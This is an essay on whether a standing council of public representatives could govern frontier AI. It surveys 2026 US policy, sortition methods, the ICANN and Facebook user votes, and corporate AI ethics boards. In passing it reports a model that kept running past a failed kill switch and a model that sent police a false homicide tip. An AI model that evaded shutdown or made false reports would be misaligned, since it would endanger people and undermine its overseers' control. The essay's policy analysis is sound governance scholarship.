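# Can a council of public representatives govern advanced AI?

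## What is a council of public representatives, and what would it govern?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such systems. Frontier developers' choices affect people who never bought their products and have no practical way to avoid the effects. Many people have therefore proposed that a body representing the public should share in those choices.

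A council of public representatives is a standing body that advises on AI matters or decides them, and whose members represent the public rather than a company or ministry. Because the council stays in place from one model to the next, its members can check whether a company kept its earlier promises. This definition includes councils whose members are elected, chosen by lottery or nominated.

Several existing kinds of body do part of this work, and people often confuse them. An ethics board is a group, usually of experts, that a company appoints to advise it on the ethics or risks of its products. An expert panel gives advice based on what is known in its field. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened one in September 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Its advisers included two professors of technology governance and a former acting head of the White House science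 office (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A citizens' assembly represents the public, since its members are residents drawn by lottery to mirror the population, but it usually takes up one question, reports and disbands. A trust holds legal power to serve a particular purpose. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, but they have no constituents. A regulator gets its powers from a statute, and its officials work for the state.

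A council could borrow from any of these bodies, for instance by choosing its members by lottery or by being established by statute. It would still need to be permanent and to have members who speak for the public, and each of these bodies lacks at least one of those features.

### Six decisions and who takes them

The most important decisions about frontier AI are whether to train a system, whether to use it inside the company, when to release it, how to secure it, how fast to proceed, and which values to train into it. In the United States, AI companies make nearly all of these decisions. No federal law covers how anyone builds, tests or deploys the most powerful systems, and no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong, as Representative Lori Trahan complained in a statement quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

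Training comes first. Company executives commit the computing power and set the date, and they answer to their own board. Anthropic recently chose to delay the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since suggested giving the government the authority to block training runs, which it now lacks.

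Companies' internal use of AI models gets less attention than release and may deserve more. A model can write code, run experiments and help build its successor long before any customer sees it. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. A rule that applied only at release would not cover a model used only internally. Two ideas for limiting such use are still proposals: Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and Newsom's advisers want the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

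Officials have come closest to having a role in release decisions. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier version (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the order does not require a licence, permit or approval (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). It does let officials join discussions about which trusted partners get a powerful model first (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order*). The company still makes the final decision, as OpenAI did when it cancelled a release at the end of September over safety concerns (the law firm Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

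Security covers keeping a model from being stolen and keeping it within its permitted bounds. Developers design these protections themselves, with uneven results. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually.

Each company sets its own pace of development, but the government influences that decision, and in September it favored speed. The law makes it hard for several companies to slow down together. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump went further and threatened the companies with criminal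 and regulatory action if they tried to slow development.

The remaining thing a council could govern is a model's values. Developers write documents describing how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution, and then train the model to fit them. Members of the public have had a small role in this. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model, and that the company later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it deployed.

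Not every choice under these six headings needs a council. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for using a democratic process when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. Decisions about pace and internal use also clearly meet these conditions. Much of security does not, because how a company guards its data centres is a job for specialists, but how much security is enough before training begins is a public question.

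### Washington's arrangements in late 2026

Three arrangements now surround these decisions in the United States. Not one has a seat for the public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting and did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. The signatories promised four things, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

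- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), during training and after deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company picks its own examiner. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for the promises to become law later.

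The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with administration officials. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Three days later, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without an auditor having examined anything.

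The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson of the FTC is one of the vice chairs. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Such outreach gives these groups much less power than a vote would.

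It is hard to tell how much power the Force has. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, told an interviewer on 12 October that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves. According to MeriTalk, he suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He also pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility law. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm "is not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) remarks that this was a striking line from an administration that had just endorsed a voluntary system. Some of the government's expectations are not public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook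 private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House kept its rulebook for frontier models private over the summer, which annoyed smaller developers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work in a statement on 15 September. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies aimed to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government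 oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a federal role. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, then stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026). The planned authority would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before deployment and certify auditors. It would also help define which models count as "frontier", and so which competitors have to submit to evaluation. The working group has discussed former officials, an investor and safety researchers for the leading posts, but had not yet approached some of them. The founders have not set out any enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

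Rivals and critics dislike the plan for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and that the new authority would have no such supervisor. Her objection seems harder to answer, because admitting more companies would address Gomez's complaint but not hers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Force's chair may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. The gap may narrow if Clayton uses this power, although permitting an organisation would not amount to supervising it.

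This could change quickly if either of two sets of proposals becomes law. On 18 November, Newsom's advisers recommended that California set binding standards and take the power to order an emergency shutdown. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories.

### How much power a council could have

People who call for "public input" into AI can mean very different things by it. Four grades of power cover most of the range.

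- **Being heard.** People may speak, and nobody has to respond. Opinion polls belong here, and so does the Force's promise of outreach.
- **Advising.** The council makes recommendations to someone who has agreed to receive them and who may ignore them in silence.
- **Advising with a right to a reasoned answer.** The recipient must follow the recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing, a rule known as comply or explain.
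- **Deciding.** The council's conclusion binds the company or the agency.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a finer scale, the Democracy Levels, adapted from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It grades how far a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", someone who can decide without anyone's approval, to a democratic process. Their example is rules on persuasion by AI. The table applies the same levels to the safety threshold that a model must pass before release, with a company as the authority and a council as the democratic process.

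| Level | What the democratic process does | The release threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | Executives set the threshold alone |
| L1 | Informs | The company consults the council when it likes, on a question it has framed, and interprets the advice as it sees fit |
| L2 | Specifies | The council writes a threshold ready for use, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
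| L3 | Binds | The council's threshold stands unless it proves technically or legally infeasible |
| L4 | Initiates | A binding review starts automatically, for example whenever a model reaches a set score on a test of dangerous skills |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies, checking one another, also decide when reviews happen and how they run |

Being heard and advising both fall at L1. A right to a reasoned answer falls just below L2. Under comply or explain, a company that does nothing has broken the rule but its old threshold stays in force, whereas at L2 the council's threshold takes effect.

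The upper levels also depend on who starts the process, which the four grades leave out. A council with binding power may never review an important release if it meets only when a company invites it. The same body can also be at different levels for different work. Ovadya and colleagues put the Oversight Board that Meta created for its social networks at L4 for rulings on individual posts and at L1 for advice on general policy. They place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at L1, and say it could have reached L2 if the company had decided in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles. On the same scale, American decisions about training, internal use, release, security and pace are all at L0 today.

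A higher level is not always better. If the participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate, binding power only locks in a poor decision, so the framework includes separate questions about the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust.

### Judging such a council

A council's formal powers are only part of what matters. A council is effective if it leads a company or government to act differently than it would have without the council. It is credible if experts, and the people who would have to act on its advice, have good reason to trust its competence and independence. Legitimacy can mean either the right to decide for others or those people's acceptance that the council has that right. A council set up by a sound statute may have the right to decide even if hardly anyone accepts its rulings.

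People use the word "accountability" for almost anything admirable in an institution. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call them to account. The second sense is more useful here because anyone can check whether the mechanism exists. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

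The definition excludes some practices that often pass for accountability. Publishing a safety report is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public on next year's model is participation rather than accountability, because it happens before the decision that a developer would have to account for. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which usually expose failures and leave parliament to act on them. So a council with no power to punish could still hold a developer to account, as long as the developer had to answer its questions and somebody else could act on its findings.

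By this measure, the Accord creates some accountability, but all of it stays inside the company. Executives will explain themselves to a committee of their own board, which can question them and demand that they fix problems. A council would move the forum outside the company. It would also be an actor itself, with power or influence over other people's work, and would owe an account to someone. Voters can remove elected members, but members drawn by lottery face no voters, so the council's designers must decide who may question them and what happens if they do the job badly.

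## Who can represent the public, and how would they be chosen?

Political theorists disagree about what makes a council's claim to represent the public true, and much of the argument goes back to Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin, an American political theorist, distinguished several meanings of representation, three of which matter for a council on AI. First, people may authorise a representative, usually through an election that also lets them withdraw the power later. Second, a representative may share people's relevant traits and experiences, which is called descriptive representation. Third, a representative may serve people's interests, regardless of who chose the representative.

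Voters could elect a council that doesn't resemble the public, such as one made up entirely of lawyers over sixty. A lottery could produce a council that closely resembles the population but that nobody voted for. Pitkin distrusted resemblance for this reason, and wrote that it left "no room for representation as accountability" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*).

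The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gives two reasons to be less strict. First, if a representative already wants what the represented want, choosing the right person carefully can do more good than monitoring and punishing them afterwards, and accountability then consists mostly of explaining decisions. Second, she thinks resemblance between representatives and the represented matters most where groups distrust one another or where people have not yet worked out what they want (she calls such interests "uncrystallized"). Frontier AI looks like such a subject, since few voters have a settled view on how dangerous a model must be before a company should hold it back. They would therefore struggle to pick a candidate by platform.

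Michael Saward, another political theorist, argues that someone becomes a representative by claiming to stand for a group and having an audience accept that claim. This explains how campaigners and charities come to speak for people who never chose them. Wendy Salkin, a philosopher, adds that an audience can make someone a representative simply by inviting them to speak for a group. On her account, the Super Intelligence Force will help decide who speaks for consumers or religious believers when it chooses whom to call. But an audience of officials or executives may prefer a spokesman who demands little, and the people he speaks for may never know he is doing so. Saward's theory is therefore more useful for explaining how a body gains standing than for judging whether it deserves that standing.

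### Four ways to fill the seats

**Election** is the only method that lets the public itself authorise members and remove them. Elected members tend not to resemble the public, because candidates tend to be people with the time, money and appetite to campaign. Where few people vote, a small organised bloc can win. Insiders can also shape the result before voting starts. In 2000 ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, proposed that outside candidates for its board should need endorsements from 10% of registered voters, while its own committee could put names directly on the ballot. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, written by an observer who also helped design the vote, says critics thought the rules unfairly favoured the committee's candidates. ICANN cut the requirement to 2%.

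**Appointment** is quick and can secure expertise. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, drawing on technical, safety and policy backgrounds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. Appointees need not resemble the public, which authorises them only indirectly, if at all. Whoever appoints them can choose people who are likely to agree, or decline to renew those who don't. A minister who does this may lose an election over it, but company executives don't face elections.

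**Nomination by interest groups** would let unions, consumer associations, churches and trade bodies each name a member. Such members often have staff who can follow an issue for years, and their organisations have a reason to support the result. People who belong to no organisation would have no representative. The main dispute is over which groups may nominate, and a rich interest can pay for several of them. ICANN's original plan gave nine of 18 board seats to technical and commercial groups and nine to ordinary users. The groups filled their seats without regard to region, and the Carter Center's observer found that this left all the geographic balancing to the users' seats.

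**Sortition**, or choosing members by lottery, is the best way to form a council that resembles the public. Nobody campaigns, and lobbyists cannot cultivate members before the draw. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues that such panels capture a wide range of experience, so their recommendations are closer to what the wider population prefers. But the public has not authorised these particular members to act for it, and organisers can tilt the result through the quotas, the framing of the question and the choice of expert witnesses.

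A legislature can supply part of what a lottery lacks by authorising the procedure in law, as it does for juries. Landemore and her co-authors wanted the United Nations to commission a global assembly on AI for a similar reason. With such backing, a lottery seems the strongest way to fill most of a council's seats, because frontier developers would have the most to gain from influencing an appointment or an obscure election. Whether people who were not selected would accept such a body is a separate question.

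### How a stratified lottery works

A plain lottery does not reliably include small groups on a small panel. If a group makes up 5% of the population, each random draw misses it with probability 0.95, so a panel of 12 has no member from the group with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%. Larger panels do better, but even a panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

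| Panel size | Average number from a 5% group | Chance of none from a 5% group | Chance of none from a 1% group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.6 | 54% | 89% |
| 40 | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |

A randomly chosen council needs 59 seats to bring the chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the public below one in twenty. Even then, the group may get only one member, who cannot speak for all of it. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

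Organisers therefore use a stratified lottery, which guarantees places to chosen groups. It has four steps:

1. They invite thousands of people at random.
2. Those who accept, often only a few in every hundred, form a pool of volunteers.
3. The organisers set quotas, an upper and a lower limit for each trait. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and region.
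4. A computer program draws a panel of the right size that meets every quota.

The quotas are needed because the volunteers are not typical of the public. College graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people. Correcting for this gives volunteers unequal chances of selection. If half of a country's adults are graduates, and 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 40, each group must fill 20 seats. A graduate volunteer then has a 6.7% chance of selection and a non-graduate 20%.

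With six or seven overlapping quotas, nobody can work out each volunteer's chance of selection by hand, and older programs did not try to control those chances. They added one person at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) showed that a widely used program of this kind gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen.

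Their replacement, LEXIMIN, chooses among whole panels. It starts with a few panels that satisfy the quotas and assigns each a probability, making the lowest chance any volunteer has of serving as high as possible. It then looks for another valid panel that would raise that minimum, adds it to the list and recalculates the probabilities. When no other panel would help, the minimum is as high as it can be. LEXIMIN breaks ties by raising the second-lowest chance, then the third, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel at random, using the assigned probabilities.

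Flanigan and her co-authors compared the two programs on ten real pools. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older program gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The improvement was substantial in nine of the pools. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

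This makes selection fair only among volunteers, since people who ignored the invitation have no chance of being chosen. Quotas on age or education cannot fix a difference in outlook between those who reply and those who don't. Quotas on single traits also don't ensure that combinations of traits are represented. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out, a panel can have enough women and enough young people but too few young women.

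Volunteers can also cheat by falsely claiming a scarce trait, which may greatly increase their chance of a seat. LEXIMIN sets no ceiling on that chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses Minimax, an alternative that keeps the highest chance as low as possible. This limits the reward for lying but no longer protects the volunteers with the lowest chances. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) drops the aim of equal chances and makes the draw as random as the quotas allow. The effect is the same as drawing panels at random until one meets every quota, which would take far too long without the paper's shortcut. Organisers then have no fairness formula to choose or defend.

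The organisers of an AI council would probably want a quota on attitudes too, since people who love or fear the technology may be the most likely to volunteer. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, whose members were chosen by lottery, set a precedent. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, 32% of the assembly's members did not think climate change was a crisis, in line with world opinion. But attitudes are the easiest trait to fake, because no document can prove them.

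### One hundred seats for the world

Before choosing a selection method, a council's designers must decide which public it represents. If they divided 100 seats among countries by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States 4. A draft from World Assembly, a project for a global body chosen by lottery, gives India 30 of 171 seats, China 29 and the entire English-speaking world 12.

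Frontier AI comes mainly from the United States and China, which would hold 21 of the 100 seats between them. The other 79 would go to people who live with the technology but whose governments have little control over the companies that make it. That is reasonable if being affected by AI entitles people to a say. It also means that votes would not match power over the technology, because the United States, which has the leading developers, would have four seats, fewer than a quarter of India's. Four people are also too few to reflect the US population. A group that makes up an eighth of Americans would have nobody among the four about 59% of the time.

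Giving seats to governments distorts representation in a different way. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, gives every government an equal seat. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, compromises by giving each member ten votes and adding more for population. In the IPU's table, China has 23 votes and Cabo Verde has 10, which still gives Cabo Verde about a thousand times as much weight per person as China.

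A global lottery is practical, at least on a small scale. To fill the Global Assembly's 100 places, organisers picked 100 random points on a map, weighted towards populated areas. One point was near Cologne, where recruiters found candidates on the street and through phone trees, according to Democracy International, a group that promotes direct democracy. An algorithm then selected members from all the candidates to match the world's population. Sixty per cent of the members came from Asia, and 70% earned $10 a day or less.

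In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that an assembly reflecting humanity's diversity, independent of governments and frontier developers, should decide how fast the technology advances. But only governments can compel a company to slow down. Her 2023 article with Sorota and Tang suggested a division of labour that fits this constraint better. A global assembly would set the outer boundaries for AI and draft a bill of rights, and local assemblies would write policies for their own legal systems. American law could then give an American council binding powers, though the council would represent only about 4% of the people its decisions affect.

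### When users could vote

Two organisations have let internet users around the world vote on how to run a technology. The first was ICANN, which held elections in October 2000 for five seats on its 19-member board, one for each region of the world. Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register to vote for free.

ICANN had informally expected about 20,000 voters at most. More than 158,000 people applied, and a late surge overwhelmed its server, so an unknown number of others could not register. To finish registering, applicants had to wait for a code by post and enter it online. ICANN (2000) counted 76,502 people who did so and 34,035 who voted. Turnout was 44.49% of those who finished registering, but hundreds of millions of people were eligible to register.

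ICANN's regional seats gave votes very unequal weight. The 130 voters in Africa chose one director, as did the 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific, so an African vote counted about 137 times as much. The Associated Press (2000) reported that ICANN had divided the vote by continent to limit American influence. The planners expected a later worldwide ballot for four more seats to restore some balance, but ICANN never held it.

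The Carter Center's observer accepted the election as valid but called registration "seriously flawed". Candidates' supporters appealed to national loyalty, and a Japanese organisation later reported that a company and some government agencies had apparently solicited votes for a Japanese candidate.

In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called for an end to its worldwide elections. He argued in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) that the world has no electoral roll or consistent way to verify identity, and that a self-selected electorate invites capture and fraud. Lynn also thought that years of argument about elections had distracted ICANN from its technical work. He called the idea "not just flawed, but fatally flawed" and proposed that governments nominate some of the directors instead. A reform committee rejected that part of his plan, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Committee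 Refines Governance Reform Proposal*. The board adopted the committee's blueprint on 28 June 2002, as ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002) records, and the worldwide elections ended. Lynn's objections to the electorate were sound, but his claim that governments better represent the public is weaker, since many internet users cannot vote their government out.

Facebook let users vote on its rules rather than on representatives. From 2009, a proposed change to its terms or privacy policy went to a vote if it drew 7,000 user comments, and the result bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, traced all 12 proposals made under the system. Three reached a vote. One of them, the proposal that introduced the system, skipped the comment stage. The turnouts below are based on vote counts from Ortutay's *Facebook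 to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009), Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 74% in favour |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | 87% against |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1.06 billion | 0.06% | 88% against |

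Facebook adopted its proposal every time. The December proposal abolished voting, and Facebook adopted it even though 589,141 people voted to keep the old rules.

Elliot Schrage, the Facebook vice president who ran the process, gave two reasons for the change. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) argued that the comment trigger rewarded quantity over quality. He had a point. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, acknowledged that privacy activists were copying and pasting comments to force votes. Earlier that year, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) said that regulators now provided a new layer of accountability, and cited a settlement with the FTC and an Irish audit. But regulators mostly check whether a company obeys the law, while users had been voting on what the company's own rules should be.

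Critics thought Facebook's voting system could never have worked. By late 2012 a binding result required more than 300 million people to vote within a week. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* called one of that year's votes a farce, saying Facebook had notified only the 2 million or so users who followed its governance page. Schrage said that for the December vote Facebook had emailed users and posted notices in news feeds. Engelmann and his co-authors found users who discovered the message in a side folder after voting had closed.

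A lower threshold would have made the votes binding, but the voters would still have been unrepresentative. A random sample of 1,000 users could have measured opinion to within about three percentage points, which was not possible with 668,872 self-selected voters. Both experiments also depended on the goodwill of the organisation being governed, because ICANN's board and Facebook's management had created the votes and could end them when they became inconvenient.

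### Children, future people and others out of reach

Every selection method leaves some people out. Invitations by post do not reach people without a fixed address, and ICANN's rules excluded them. Children are a far larger group, roughly three in ten people alive today. They cannot vote, and lotteries usually have a minimum age of 16 or 18. Yet they count when seats are allocated by population, so India would get several of its 18 seats because of its children, though adults would fill them all.

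Salkin argues that someone unlike a group's members may speak for them when they cannot get into the forum themselves or when the task would burden them too much. Both conditions can apply to children, and older children can at least tell their representative when he misrepresents them.

People not yet born cannot authorise a representative or reject a claim made in their name, and no sample can resemble them, so a representative can only act for them. According to Pitkin, the view that interests are objective and can exist apart from any particular person goes back to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke. On this view, someone could represent an interest before the people who will hold it are born. But such a representative is almost impossible to contradict. One advocate could demand faster AI development because it may bring cures sooner, and another could demand a halt because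 a catastrophe might mean future people never exist. A council could give such an advocate the right to speak and to demand answers, but no vote.

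## What became of the ethics boards that AI companies appointed?

Companies that wanted outside advice on AI have mostly set up ethics boards. Four such bodies left enough of a record to judge: those at Google, DeepMind's health business, the police supplier Axon and OpenAI. All four could only advise, whereas Meta's Oversight Board has binding power, though only over individual posts.

### Google's nine-day council

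On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to give outside views on hard questions that arose under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

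Google chose the members, who included Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. It also chose Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalls that Google said it wanted people from varied backgrounds who knew things its staff didn't, would criticise it bluntly and could still change their minds.

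Google employees objected to James because of her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand people, including Google staff and outside academics, had signed a protest letter by 1 April. Three days later more than 2,300 employees had signed, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Gibbens's appointment also renewed an internal dispute over military uses of AI. Acquisti quit within days of the announcement, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Floridi called the invitation to James a "grave error" and urged Google to remove her, but he and Bryson stayed on the council. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, which had never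 met.

People disagree about how much the council's cancellation mattered. Members were due to spend the whole first meeting, a full day, testing a draft policy on face recognition. Bryson believes they would have done it well and that everyone is less safe because they couldn't. Kelsey Piper of Vox thought the council was badly designed, an "unpaid, toothless position" whose holders could not understand all of Google's AI work in four meetings. They may both be right, because eight clever outsiders can find the flaws in one draft policy in a day but can't oversee a company in a few meetings.

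The protest was partly about representation. In their letter, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, the employees called for representatives of vulnerable communities to be "at the center of decision-making". Google had told Bryson that it didn't intend any member to represent a particular class of people. It wanted a range of opinions, but its critics saw a list of people whom Google thought deserved a say. A company that picks every member itself can defend a disputed choice only by appealing to its own judgement, whereas after an election or a lottery Google could at least have pointed to the procedure.

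### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had already tried a much stronger arrangement. When it launched a health business in February 2016, it set up a panel of nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise the work. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, appointed them personally. He wrote in the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) that he wanted people who would "yell at us". The reviewers elected their own chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

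Their terms were unusually generous. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda, saw unredacted contracts and hired outside experts without asking DeepMind's permission. The company gave them £50,000 a year and covered the excess when they spent £59,315. In return, they had to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say over its contents.

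Most of the controversy concerned Streams, a phone app that alerts hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. It used a standard health service formula rather than AI. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app. Criticism in *New Scientist* and elsewhere in 2016 led the two sides to replace their contract that November, eight months before the review panel published anything, so the press deserves more of the credit for the correction than the panel does.

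The reviewers did a good deal of useful checking, mostly through people they hired:

- A lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence.
- A security firm examined the app and the data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. The reviewers published its findings.
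- Ergonomics consultants noticed, among other things, that clinicians couldn't work the screen in surgical gloves.

The lawyer's opinion cleared the company but not the arrangement. A day before the report came out, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with data protection law. The panel had no authority to review the hospital, so it did not comment on the hospital's conduct. The panel also lacked a data protection specialist. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* quoted Jon Baines, chair of an association of data protection officers, who broadly approved of the findings but wanted such a specialist on the panel.

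DeepMind acted on much of the advice. After the reviewers asked it to publish its future contracts with public bodies, it put its agreements with two more hospital trusts on its website. The reviewers had also complained that it was doing too little to involve the public. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called public involvement the area of "most radical transformation". The company now had a user group of more than 50 patients and carers, although the reviewers said the group was not ethnically or socially diverse enough and objected that DeepMind paid its members in shop vouchers.

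DeepMind had promised to do more than the law required, and in their second report the reviewers also asked whether its parent company, Alphabet, could order it to stop. They recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. Dominic King, who led the business, replied within weeks in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He promised work on the business model, the clarity of contracts, user testing and patient involvement, but offered nothing that would bind Alphabet.

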